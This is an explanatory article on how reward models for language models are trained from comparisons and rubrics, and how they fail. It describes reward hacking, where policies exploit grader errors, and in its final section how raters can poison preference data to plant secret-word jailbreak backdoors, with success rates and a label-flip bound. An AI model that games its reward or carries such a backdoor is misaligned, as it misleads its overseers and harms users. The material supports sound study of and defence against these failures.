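# Learned Reward Signals in AI: How They Are Trained, What They Know and How They Are Manipulated

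## What a learned reward signal is

A learned reward signal is a score that one machine-learning model gives to another model's output, and that the other model is trained to increase. It is used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system makes many attempts, receives a number (the reward) for each, and shifts towards whatever scored higher. In a board game the reward is easy to specify because the rules determine who wins, but there is no formula for a good answer to a medical question. Developers therefore train a model to predict how people would judge such an answer, and use the prediction as the reward. Some predictions are wrong, and the system learns from those as readily as from the right ones.

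### One answer through the loop

Suppose someone who takes lisinopril, a common blood-pressure drug, asks an assistant whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore back. A careful answer would warn that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure and that taking the two drugs together can strain the kidneys. It would suggest taking paracetamol or talking to a pharmacist.

The assistant is a language model. It writes one word or piece of a word at a time. At every step it computes probabilities for what comes next and draws from them at random, so the same question can produce many different answers. The rule that produces those probabilities is called the policy. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything that has happened so far to a distribution over the next action. Here, the history is the question plus the words already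 written, and the action is the next word. People also use "the policy" loosely to mean the system being trained.

The developers want the answer to be accurate, safe for this particular person, and readable. This is the intended objective, which Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write as $r^*(x,y)$ for a question $x$ and an answer $y$ in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They stress that training never has access to it. Training instead uses a measurable proxy, $\tilde r(x,y)$, and the problems with learned rewards come from the difference between the two. The proxy in our example is a reward model, which is trained to score an answer by how good people would judge it to be. The simplest kind reads the question and the answer and outputs one number in a single pass, with no written reasoning.

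The policy might write four answers to the ibuprofen question, which the reward model scores 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, for an average of 0.6. A training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters to make the 0.9 answer somewhat more probable and the two below-average answers somewhat less probable. An answer's advantage is how far its score exceeds the expected score, which here is the average. The process repeats for many rounds with other questions. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* says that high-reward answers gradually become more likely and low-reward answers less likely. The person with the sore back has no part in this process, so if the reward model gave the 0.9 to a long, confident answer that left out the kidneys, training still makes that answer more probable.

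*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) reports this happening in a policy trained on about 12,500 medical questions. Each question came with a rubric, a weighted list of things a good answer should contain. A cheap language model, GPT-4o-mini, served as the reward model. It marked which criteria an answer met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three much stronger models graded the answers against the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training. The training score climbed steeply, while the stronger graders' score rose much less and then levelled off. Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria for which the policy had newly begun to earn credit and calculated the share that all three stronger graders rejected. That share rose from 39% to 65%.

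The strong graders can also be wrong, though they matched human graders about as well as human graders tend to match one another. In roughly a third of the false credits, across the medical runs and a parallel set on science questions, the criterion required two things and the grader gave credit for an answer that supplied only one. In our example, an answer that mentions blood pressure but omits the kidneys would get full credit. With a better grader during training, the share of false credits on medical questions stayed between 15% and 21% and showed no upward trend, so much of the damage depended on the grader.

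Developers usually also charge the policy for moving away from where it started. The distance they charge for is the KL divergence. To compute it, sample answers from the trained policy, take for each the natural logarithm of its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the original one, and average. The unit is the nat. If the original policy gave two possible answers equal odds and the trained one splits them 90 to 10, the divergence is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)$, or about 0.37 nats; an unchanged policy scores zero. Training then maximises

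$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy under training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the one it started as, and $\beta$ the price per nat. The reasoning behind the charge is that a reward model is least reliable on answers unlike those it learned from, so it pays to stay near familiar ground. The charge corrects no error in the scores, though. An ordinary-looking answer that the reward model overrates is still overrated.

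### Reward and value

The ibuprofen answer gets a reward only once it is finished, but a half-written version already has a value, which is the average reward the policy gets when it completes the answer from that point. If the policy finishes the same half-written answer ten times, and six of the finished versions score 0.9 and four score 0.2, the half-written answer has a value of 0.62. A value function, or critic, is a model that learns to predict this average without writing the ten endings.

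The value of a partial response depends on the policy that will finish it. The same opening paragraph has a higher value if the policy reliably goes on to mention the kidneys. Value also depends on the reward model, including its errors. If the reward model scores long responses too highly, a long-winded opening has a high value, and a critic that predicts this is accurate even though the reward is flawed.

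*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on a language model from the Chinese company StepFun, gives an example of the two working together. Some answers hit the length limit before they finish. A reward of zero would treat these interrupted answers as failed ones, so the developers used the critic's estimate at the cut-off point instead. Training stayed stable even when a fifth of the answers were cut off.

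The two ideas are easy to confuse in process reward models, which score each step of a solution. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, point out that a step's label can mean either that the step itself is correct or that it makes a good final answer likely. For example, a true but irrelevant paragraph on the history of ibuprofen is correct but does almost nothing to improve the final answer. If the policy makes a slip but nearly always corrects it two lines later, the step is incorrect but a good final answer is still likely.

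### Why rewards came to be learned

The older practice was to write the reward by hand. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked what one would write for a robot that is to clean a table or scramble an egg. The formula has to use the robot's sensor readings, and a simple one that roughly captures the task will often reward behaviour nobody wanted. Having a person score every attempt avoids the formula but costs far too much, since these systems need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. (The sums have not become kinder: each round of preference training for Step 3.5 Flash used 512 prompts with eight answers apiece, which makes 4,096 answers to score.)

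"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes a way to learn the reward from a small number of human judgements. Three processes ran at the same time. The policy acted and trained on the current reward estimate, a person compared pairs of clips of its behaviour, each a second or two long, and the reward estimate kept adjusting to fit the comparisons so far. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task for which a reward formula seems hard to write.

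The same experiments showed the characteristic failure of learned reward signals. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, without updating the reward model afterward, a system playing the video game Pong sometimes played endless volleys. It had learned to avoid losing points but not to score, because the reward model had captured only part of the goal.

Leike and colleagues named the approach reward modelling. They proposed learning *what* to achieve from people and leaving *how* to achieve it to reinforcement learning. This assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that for many tasks judging a result is easier than producing it. The second assumption is weaker for medicine than for backflips. They concede that it fails for yes-or-no questions, such as "is ibuprofen safe for me?", where checking the answer is as hard as giving it. They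 argue that asking for an explanation as well helps, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to write. That seems right if the rater knows some pharmacology, but doubtful otherwise.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-3 as a language assistant in three steps. First, about 40 contractors wrote example answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked the resulting policy's outputs, and a reward model learned to predict the rankings. Finally, OpenAI trained the policy to maximise the reward model's score, with a KL penalty to limit over-optimisation, in which the proxy's score keeps rising while real quality falls. The value function started as a copy of the reward model. Contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original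 GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

The contractors in that work agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so the reward model had no single standard to learn. Ouyang and colleagues said explicitly that the system had learned the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not "human values" in any broader sense.

### Learned and checkable rewards in 2026

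Much of the work on mathematics and programming has since moved to checkable rewards, where a fixed test compares the final answer with a known one or runs the code against test cases. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a 2026 survey, says that such problems no longer need a reward model. But it adds that DeepSeek-R1, the best-known reasoning model trained this way, still went through preference-based training in its later stages to improve its language.

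Checkable rewards also have limits. Liu and colleagues note that these rewards require a known answer for comparison and usually arrive only at the end. Wang and colleagues add that checking only the final answer can give full marks to a lucky guess backed by made-up reasoning.

Most developers therefore use both. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on a later model from the same Chinese company, describes fixed rules and test cases for work that is easy to verify. For other work, the company replaced scalar reward models with the policy itself, which judges answers using rubrics and is trained on judging as well as answering. StepFun used fixed checkers for logic, code and instruction-following. For matters of preference, it used a reasoning judge that compares answers with a reference. It used learned verifiers even for science and mathematics, where they beat a standard rule-based checker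 by 2 percentage points on average. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) likewise found that a strong learned verifier matters most when the answers are hard to check. How checkable an answer is, even in mathematics, is therefore a matter of degree.

Answers to the ibuprofen question are hard to verify. *Health-SCORE* (2026) trained models on open-ended health questions with rubric scores as the reward, and got better results by picking the criteria relevant to each question than by applying a fixed set of dimensions. Developers still use human choices too. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic lists "preference selection" among the jobs it pays workers to do. Liu and colleagues describe developers also using reward models outside the training loop, to pick the best of several candidate answers and to filter training data. An overrated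 answer does harm in those uses as well.

### Three ways the signal goes wrong

Reward hacking does not require bad intent. The policy produces varied answers, some happen to exploit an error in the reward, and training makes those more common. Leike and colleagues reproduce an example from Atari games in which a new system was trained against a frozen reward model. Its score from the reward model rose while its actual game score collapsed. Wang and colleagues cite a strict definition, under which hacking requires true performance to fall. Most people use the term more loosely, for any high score that comes from exploiting an error. The medical experiment arguably meets both definitions, since on HealthBench, a separate test of health answers, the policy trained with the cheap grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

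In adversarial manipulation, a person deliberately looks for inputs that the signal will misjudge, sometimes by running a search program. For example, if a health website uses a reward model to choose which submitted answers to display, a supplement seller might try different phrasings until one scores well. The seller may find the same flaw that a policy would have found in training, and Leike and colleagues warn that a policy could find such adversarial inputs by itself. But the seller can write anything and aim for one particular misjudgment, whereas training moves the policy towards whatever scores well on average across its training questions.

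Someone can also corrupt the data a reward signal is learned from. If a drug company pays a rater to always prefer answers that recommend its pill, the reward model will learn that preference. Learning more accurately from the rater's choices would not help, because the choices themselves are corrupt. Leike and colleagues classify interference with the feedback as reward tampering, along with interference in the code that computes the reward. They observe that addressing it may require protecting the software, the hardware and the feedback instead of making the reward model more accurate.

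### What a builder has to decide

Anyone building a learned reward signal first decides what people will compare and how to turn their choices into a score, then whose feedback to accept and how to detect dishonest feedback. For long tasks, it may be worth training a value function to score unfinished answers. The builder also has to decide whether an instant score carries enough information for the task or whether the judge should reason in writing first, which is slower and takes more compute. Before any training run, the builder needs to test the signal and probably harden it against the exploits that the tests uncover. The builder then chooses how far to optimize the policy against the signal and what to monitor during the run.

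## Training a reward model from comparisons

People struggle to score answers out of ten consistently from one day to the next. They find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer, so most reward models learn from these comparisons. Training has to turn many comparisons into a way to score any answer, including answers that nobody compared.

### Sampling, labelling and the scoring head

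Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Direct Preference Optimization*. The developer starts with a language model that already imitates good answers, gives it the ibuprofen question and collects two answers, A and B. A might warn about blood pressure and the kidneys, while B mentions only blood pressure. A rater reads both and picks one. The developer stores the question, the chosen answer and the rejected answer, then repeats the process for thousands of other questions.

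Because both answers come from the same model, they are often close in quality. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, reports significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task similarly and were trying to be consistent. The researchers gave the contractors written instructions and about 100 example comparisons. The contractors matched the researchers' own choices 38% of the time when judging sentiment and 46% when judging summaries, compared with 25% for random guessing.

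The reward model is usually a copy of the same language model with a different last layer. In the original model, the earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers, and the last layer turns that list into probabilities for the next word. The reward model instead ends in a scoring head, which holds one weight for each number in the list. The score is the sum of the numbers, each multiplied by its weight. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers usually take the score at the last token (a word or piece of a word). The network has not processed the whole answer before that point. The scoring head starts untrained, but the earlier layers keep what they learned from the model's original training text.

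### The Bradley–Terry model

Fitting the weights requires a rule that connects scores to choices. The most common one comes from the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $r(A)$ and $r(B)$ are the two scores, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ squeezes their difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5. The loss for one comparison is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice:

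$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

Training adjusts the weights to make the average loss as small as possible.

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1.0, so the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is 0.73. If the rater chooses A, the loss is $-\ln 0.73$, or 0.31. If the rater chooses B, or someone reverses the label when recording it, the loss is $-\ln 0.27$, or 1.31.

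Each comparison pushes on the gap with a force equal to the probability the model gave to the answer the rater rejected. At a gap of 1.0, a vote for A widens the gap with a force of 0.27, and a vote for B narrows it with a force of 0.73. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, these pushes cancel out and the gap stays at 1.0. A 90% majority would hold it at about 2.2. If every rater chooses A, the gap never settles, because widening it always lowers the loss a little further. To restrain abnormally large scores, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) add a term that keeps the scores in each training batch centred on zero (*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*).

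### What comparisons leave open

Adding 5 to both scores makes them 6.2 and 5.2, but the difference is still 1.0, so the probability and both possible losses don't change. Comparisons can therefore teach the model only the differences between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the reward model "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device."

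The unknown constant can also vary from question to question. Rafailov and colleagues show that two reward functions predict the same choices if they differ by an amount that depends only on the question. So a poem that scores 3.0 is not necessarily better than the ibuprofen answer that scores 1.2. This does little harm in training, where an answer's advantage comes from comparing it with other answers to the same question. Rafailov and colleagues prove that both reward functions lead to the same best policy under a KL penalty. But it is a problem for a health website that publishes every answer scoring above 1.0, because the comparisons do not determine where 1.0 lies. Developers often shift the scores to average zero, but that is only a convention. A developer who needs absolute scores can collect ratings and fit those directly, as the survey by Liu and colleagues describes, but this relies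 on raters using the scale consistently.

Some sets of choices fit no assignment of scores. For example, three equal groups of raters might rank three answers in the orders A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two-thirds of raters would then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such cycles arise when different qualities dominate different comparisons, such as brevity in one pair and safety in the next.

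Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) work out what the fit recovers in general, in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* When no scores reproduce the choices exactly, training finds the closest Bradley–Terry model, with "closest" measured by KL divergence and weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. They also identify a case where the model fits perfectly: the winning and losing answers to each question come independently from two separate sources. The score then equals

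$$r(x,y) = \ln \frac{p_+(y \mid x)}{p_-(y \mid x)},$$

the log of how much more likely the answer is to come from the source of winners than from the source of losers. That should worry anyone who makes cheap training pairs by having a strong model write the winners and a weak one write the losers. The fit will be excellent, but the reward model will have learned to recognise the strong model's writing.

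*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the chip company NVIDIA, made synthetic pairs the other way round, with good answers from a weaker model and bad answers from a stronger one. The stronger model was led to write bad answers by, for example, giving it a slightly off-topic version of the question. According to the paper, the two answers in a pair would otherwise have been too easy to tell apart.

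### Sixty mild preferences against forty strong ones

The procedure so far treats all the choices as if one person had made them. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a short ibuprofen answer, A, by 1 point each, and that the other 40% have kidney trouble and prefer a longer answer, B, by 10 points each. On average, people are 3.4 points better off with B. But each person casts one vote per comparison, however strongly they feel, so A wins 60% of the time and its score ends up about 0.41 higher than B's.

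*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income, health or interpretation of the instructions. In the paper's example, a college-admissions assistant learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most of its customers are well off and would rather read about something else.

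They prove that if raters compare every pair of answers equally often, Bradley–Terry training ranks the answers by Borda count, a voting rule that orders candidates by their average win rate against all the others. The ranking therefore depends on which other answers are in the data. If a third answer, C, is added, and the 60% rank the answers A, B, C while the 40% rank them B, C, A, then A beats each of the others 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, for an average of 70%. B now scores higher than A, although every rater's preference between A and B is unchanged.

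The 60–40 result also assumes that people with a mild preference act on it every time. If they pick A only 73% of the time, A wins 44% of all comparisons and B comes out ahead. Inconsistent choices can therefore reveal some information about how strongly people feel, but a developer looking at pooled votes cannot tell a wavering majority from a firm minority. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes also recording how long each rater takes to choose, using a model in which people decide faster when they feel more strongly.

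The average is a debatable target. It gives extra weight to people with strong feelings, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Under Borda count, however, raters can gain by misreporting what they prefer. Choosing between the two rules is a political decision, which developers make, probably without noticing, when they pool comparisons.

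Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect on a public dataset in which raters judged half the pairs on helpfulness and the other half on harmlessness. They trained one reward model on each half and one on both. They then counted how often each model scored a harmful response above a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, which is a request designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. The model trained on helpfulness did so 52% of the time and the one trained on harmlessness 4% of the time, though the harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. Mixing the two sets of judgments without keeping track of which question each rater had answered produced this compromise, which no rater had asked for.

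Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a spread of possible scores for each answer. The spread widened when they mixed the two kinds of label, so a wide spread can alert a developer to context that nobody recorded. When they used the average score, this model preferred the harmful response about as often as the ordinary model did, or slightly more often. When they scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its spread instead, the rate fell to 13% in the better of two versions. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary combined model.

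Recording which rater made each comparison would allow other remedies. *PEBS* (2026) argues that pooling the comparisons produces a reward model of an average rater who may not resemble any real one, and instead adjusts the calibration for each rater. Anonymous pairwise comparisons do not contain enough information for this. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, finding distinct types of rater in the data requires rankings of at least three answers.

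The choice of raters also affects what a reward model learns. *Whose Gold?* (2026) examines 10,461 comparisons of answers from six language models, each labelled twice by crowdworkers and twice by screened experts. The two groups disagreed substantially about individual pairs, yet they ranked the six models in the same order. Reward models learn from the individual pairs, so the disagreement matters for training even when the rankings match. With ten models to rank instead of six, the same amount of disagreement would have changed the order with a probability of 0.86.

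### People, written principles and rubrics

Human labels are slow to collect, so the datasets built from them are fairly small. *Nemotron-Cascade* trained its reward model on 82,000 pairs. Of these, 10,000 came from HelpSteer2, where people rated each answer on qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and 40,000 came from HelpSteer3, where people marked their preference on a scale from −3 to 3. The plain Bradley–Terry loss uses only which answer was preferred, not by how much. The rest of the pairs came from in-house data, including the synthetic pairs.

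To get beyond this scale, developers have language models do most of the labelling. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million preference pairs, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. People first checked pairs over eight rounds. They could use search engines and AI assistants but had to make the final judgement themselves. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and tested it on the human-labelled ones. They then found unlabelled pairs that resembled its mistakes and had a group of strong language models label them, given similar human-labelled pairs as examples. This stage produced about a million pairs. After that, the researchers used agreement with the trained reward models, without human checks, to decide which of the remaining pairs to trust.

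The final reward models used the plain Bradley–Terry loss and outperformed the other open models of their time on seven benchmarks. Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that altered loss functions had brought no consistent gain to an earlier family of reward models, and their own experiments suggest that careful curation mattered as well as the quantity of data. These results are good evidence that a developer with a limited budget should spend it on data. The term "human preferences" only loosely describes the data used here, because AI models supplied nearly all the labels, while people supplied the examples and the tests.

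AI labellers can also work from written principles. A developer might write "prefer the answer that mentions drug interactions" and have a language model apply this to each pair. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), the report on a later NVIDIA model, describes a reasoning judge that follows such principles when given them and otherwise judges general helpfulness. After each round of training, the developers looked for weaknesses in the policy and could target them in the next round by changing the principles, without retraining the judge. A scalar reward model doesn't take written principles, so changing what it rewards means collecting new comparisons.

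Anyone can read and dispute written principles, which nobody can do with 82,000 votes. But the principles cover only what their writers thought of, and the labelling model has to interpret every vague word. The judges have usually learned from human choices themselves. NVIDIA trained the judge in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) on HelpSteer3, synthetic safety data, and public votes from a website where people compare chatbots.

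Rubrics go further and split the judgement into weighted items. People can write them, but AI models now often do. For *RankBuffer* (2026), a language model read each question and seven answers to it, ranked from best to worst, then wrote three to five criteria with weights from 1 to 5. This design still uses comparisons, but they reach the policy as a short explanation of why the better answers were better. Another model then has to apply the criteria reliably. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training such a model. Several leading models marked each sample answer, and the new model learned to reproduce the median credit for each criterion.

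A rubric score counts the items an answer satisfies, so it has a meaningful zero, unlike a Bradley–Terry score. But qualities outside the rubric don't count toward the score. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found that training on rubrics raised the coverage of science answers from 51.8 to 62.9 but made them less focused. One AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, preferred the trained model's answers in 262 of 300 comparisons. At most 1% of the answers it preferred passed a test for avoiding redundancy, compared with 35–42% of the untrained model's answers. Another judge, GPT-5.6-luna, rated the extra completeness as not worth the length. The two judges disagree about what makes a good answer, much as human raters do, so a developer's choice of judge affects which answers count as better.

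Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) combine rubrics with comparisons in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They argue that judges who apply a fixed rubric are often imprecise, so a policy can learn to exploit them. In their method, the judge compares pairs of answers, which separates good from bad more finely than absolute marks do, and the criteria change during training. People preferred the trained model's creative writing to the original model's 70.5% of the time. On HealthBench, which tests health answers, the trained model improved on the original by 14.6% and beat a model trained with a separate rubric for each question.

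Large developers now mix these sources. *DeepSeek-V4* reports needing only a small, varied set of human annotations once the policy judged answers with rubrics. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA still collects new human preference data but now rewards the policy with the average of separate rubric scores instead of a single overall score. Developers increasingly use people's choices to train the judge, whose scores then train the policy.

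### Reward without a separate reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization*, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. The method starts from the training objective that weighs reward against KL divergence. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises this objective has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

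In words, the best policy takes the original probability of each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \ln Z(x),$$

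and the last term depends only on the question. The Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between answers to the same question, so the term cancels. What remains, $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, is the implicit reward: an answer has a high one if training made it much more probable than it was. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry loss in place of the scores and adjusts the policy until its implicit rewards predict the raters' choices.

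With $\beta = 0.1$, suppose training doubles the probability of the chosen answer and halves that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then 0.07 and −0.07, which imply a probability of only 0.53 that the rater prefers the chosen answer. To reach the 0.73 of the earlier example, the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has to grow by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small changes per token can produce this growth in a long answer, because the answer's probability is a product over all its tokens. If the chosen answer has 200 tokens, making each about 5% more probable is enough.

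Rafailov and colleagues found DPO at least as effective as the usual two-stage method on sentiment, summaries and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, and considerably simpler to run. Like ordinary reward modelling, it counts mild and strong preferences equally and pools the judgments of everyone who made the comparisons. A developer who uses DPO still trains a reward model implicitly, but has no separate scorer to inspect.

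### What the base model brings

The formula for the implicit reward works for any two language models, even unrelated ones. It can express the difference between them as a reward, showing which answers one would have to reward to turn the first model into the second. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) applied it to Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, two families of openly available models that developers often turn into reward models. Their paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, traces differences between reward models back to the language models they were built from.

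The researchers first tested ten leading reward models, four built on Gemma and six on Llama, on 54 prompts. Half the prompts were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and the other half asked for the worst thing. Each reward model scored a long list of one-word answers. They then used a dictionary from psychology to pick out words of agency, such as "success" and "freedom", which concern individual goals, and words of communion, such as "love" and "friends", which concern relationships.

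For the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the worst thing, the pattern reversed. The effect was medium-sized, about 0.4 standard deviations. The difference was relative, as both groups had more communion words than agency words among their ten top-scoring words. Gemma-based models had on average five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models had 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

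The same split appeared in the probabilities that Gemma and Llama themselves gave to these words, both in the versions trained to follow instructions and in the earlier versions trained only to predict text. When the researchers computed the implicit reward that would turn a Gemma model into a Llama model, they had to give less weight to words that both models were very unlikely to produce, because tiny probabilities can produce huge ratios. With that correction, "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, and the gap mostly grew with model size.

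Finished reward models differ in many ways besides their base model, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma and a 3-billion-parameter Llama on the same 77,000 preference pairs, with identical settings and the Bradley–Terry loss. The gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first 4,000 of 9,578 training steps, and then stopped narrowing without ever closing.

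They also trained on subsets of a different dataset, ranging from 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, and found that the amount of data mattered but its source made little difference. It took about 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate the split between Gemma and Llama. That is more than the 82,000 pairs used in *Nemotron-Cascade*, although the threshold may well differ for other base models. For Alibaba's Qwen, which leaned towards communion even more strongly than Gemma, the gap remained even with the most data they tried. They also found a striking gap in existing reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. The method used to train those models was designed to preserve the base model's language abilities, and it may have preserved its leanings as well.

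The experiments are limited because all 54 prompts are versions of one question and its opposite, the reward models that the researchers trained themselves were small, and the answers were one word long, much shorter than a paragraph of medical advice. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in somewhat longer responses, but it is still unclear how much the base model shifts the score of a full ibuprofen answer.

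Even so, the controlled comparison shows that a reward model does not simply represent human preferences. The two models learned from the same human choices, so those choices cannot explain the difference between them. A plausible explanation is that few of the 77,000 pairs had any bearing on what the greatest thing in the world is, and that where the comparisons barely constrain a score, it depends on the base model's existing associations. It is still reasonable to say that a reward model predicts which of two answers a particular group of raters, or an AI standing in for them, would choose on questions similar to those in its data.

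A developer can find places where a reward model's scores may not reflect the raters' judgments by training two reward models on the same comparisons from different base models. Where the two disagree, at least one model's scores reflect something other than those judgments. Agreement is weaker evidence that the scores come from the raters, because base models can share a bias, as Gemma and Qwen do.

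## Guarding the feedback the signal is learned from

The human choices that a reward model learns to predict may be dishonest or poorly informed. A hired rater may lie, and an ordinary user may press thumbs-up because an answer was pleasant to read. A policy trained on human approval may also learn to write wrong answers that careful people accept.

### Raters who tamper with the comparisons

Data poisoning means altering training data so that the finished model misbehaves. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied how a hired rater could poison preference data. The rater writes prompts that ask for something harmful, adds the same secret word to each, and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. This is meant to create a backdoor, so that the policy behaves well until someone types the secret word. To simulate such a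 rater, they took comparisons from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset in which people had picked the less harmful answer, and altered a random portion of them.

A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on the unaltered data scored the safer answer higher 73% of the time. Altering 0.5% of the comparisons, 212 in all, cut this to 42.5% when the prompt contained the secret word, and altering 5% cut it to 28%. On ordinary prompts, accuracy stayed at about 74% even with 10% of the comparisons altered, so a standard accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

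The policy was harder to corrupt than the reward model. When Rando and Tramèr trained policies against these reward models, the backdoor appeared only once they had altered 5% of the comparisons, or 3% with twice as much training or an attack limited to a single topic. A rater can choose some of the prompts, but the policy writes its own answers during reinforcement learning, and the reward model can favour a harmful answer only if the policy produces one. The attack also works only if the developer reuses the rater's prompts to train the policy and never checks the labels.

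Rando and Tramèr concluded that this kind of training is surprisingly robust. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) give reason to doubt this in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They poisoned the example answers that a policy first learns to imitate and the comparisons later used to train the reward model, separately and together. Altering 90 of 4,500 example refusals created a backdoor that worked more than 90% of the time, but further training on clean comparisons brought this close to zero. Altering only the reward model's data, by changing 5% of the comparisons, also had almost no effect. Doing both worked in the larger models they tested, because the clean training had only suppressed the backdoor and a poisoned reward model brought it back.

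In their 2023 experiment, Rando and Tramèr also put their altered data into the imitation stage, for simplicity, and reported that the attack works without this step. Sanderson and colleagues used comparisons from the same source and found that the attack barely works without it. The two studies used different models, so the disagreement is unresolved. Either way, a developer could test each dataset separately, approve both, and still release a policy with a backdoor.

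DPO, which has no separate reward model, is easier to poison. Sanderson and colleagues needed to alter only 2% of the comparisons for a backdoor that worked every time, or 1% if they also altered 0.5% of the example refusals. A likely reason is that each altered comparison contains the harmful answer, so the policy does not have to generate it itself.

When a reward model trains on comparisons, reversing one vote changes the total push on the gap between two scores by exactly 1, however wide the gap is. This is because the forces of the two possible votes (0.27 and 0.73 in the earlier ibuprofen example) always add up to 1. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, prove the equivalent for DPO with a simplified kind of policy. From it they derive the minimum number of labels, $k$, that an attacker must flip to make training end at a chosen policy:

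$$k \ge \frac{\lVert g \rVert}{2\beta}.$$

Here $\lVert g \rVert$ measures how strongly training on the original data would pull the policy away from the attacker's target, and one flip can cancel at most $2\beta$ of that pull. The pull is strong if thousands of honest comparisons contradict the attacker, but it may be weak if hardly any are relevant to the target, as with a secret word that no honest rater has typed.

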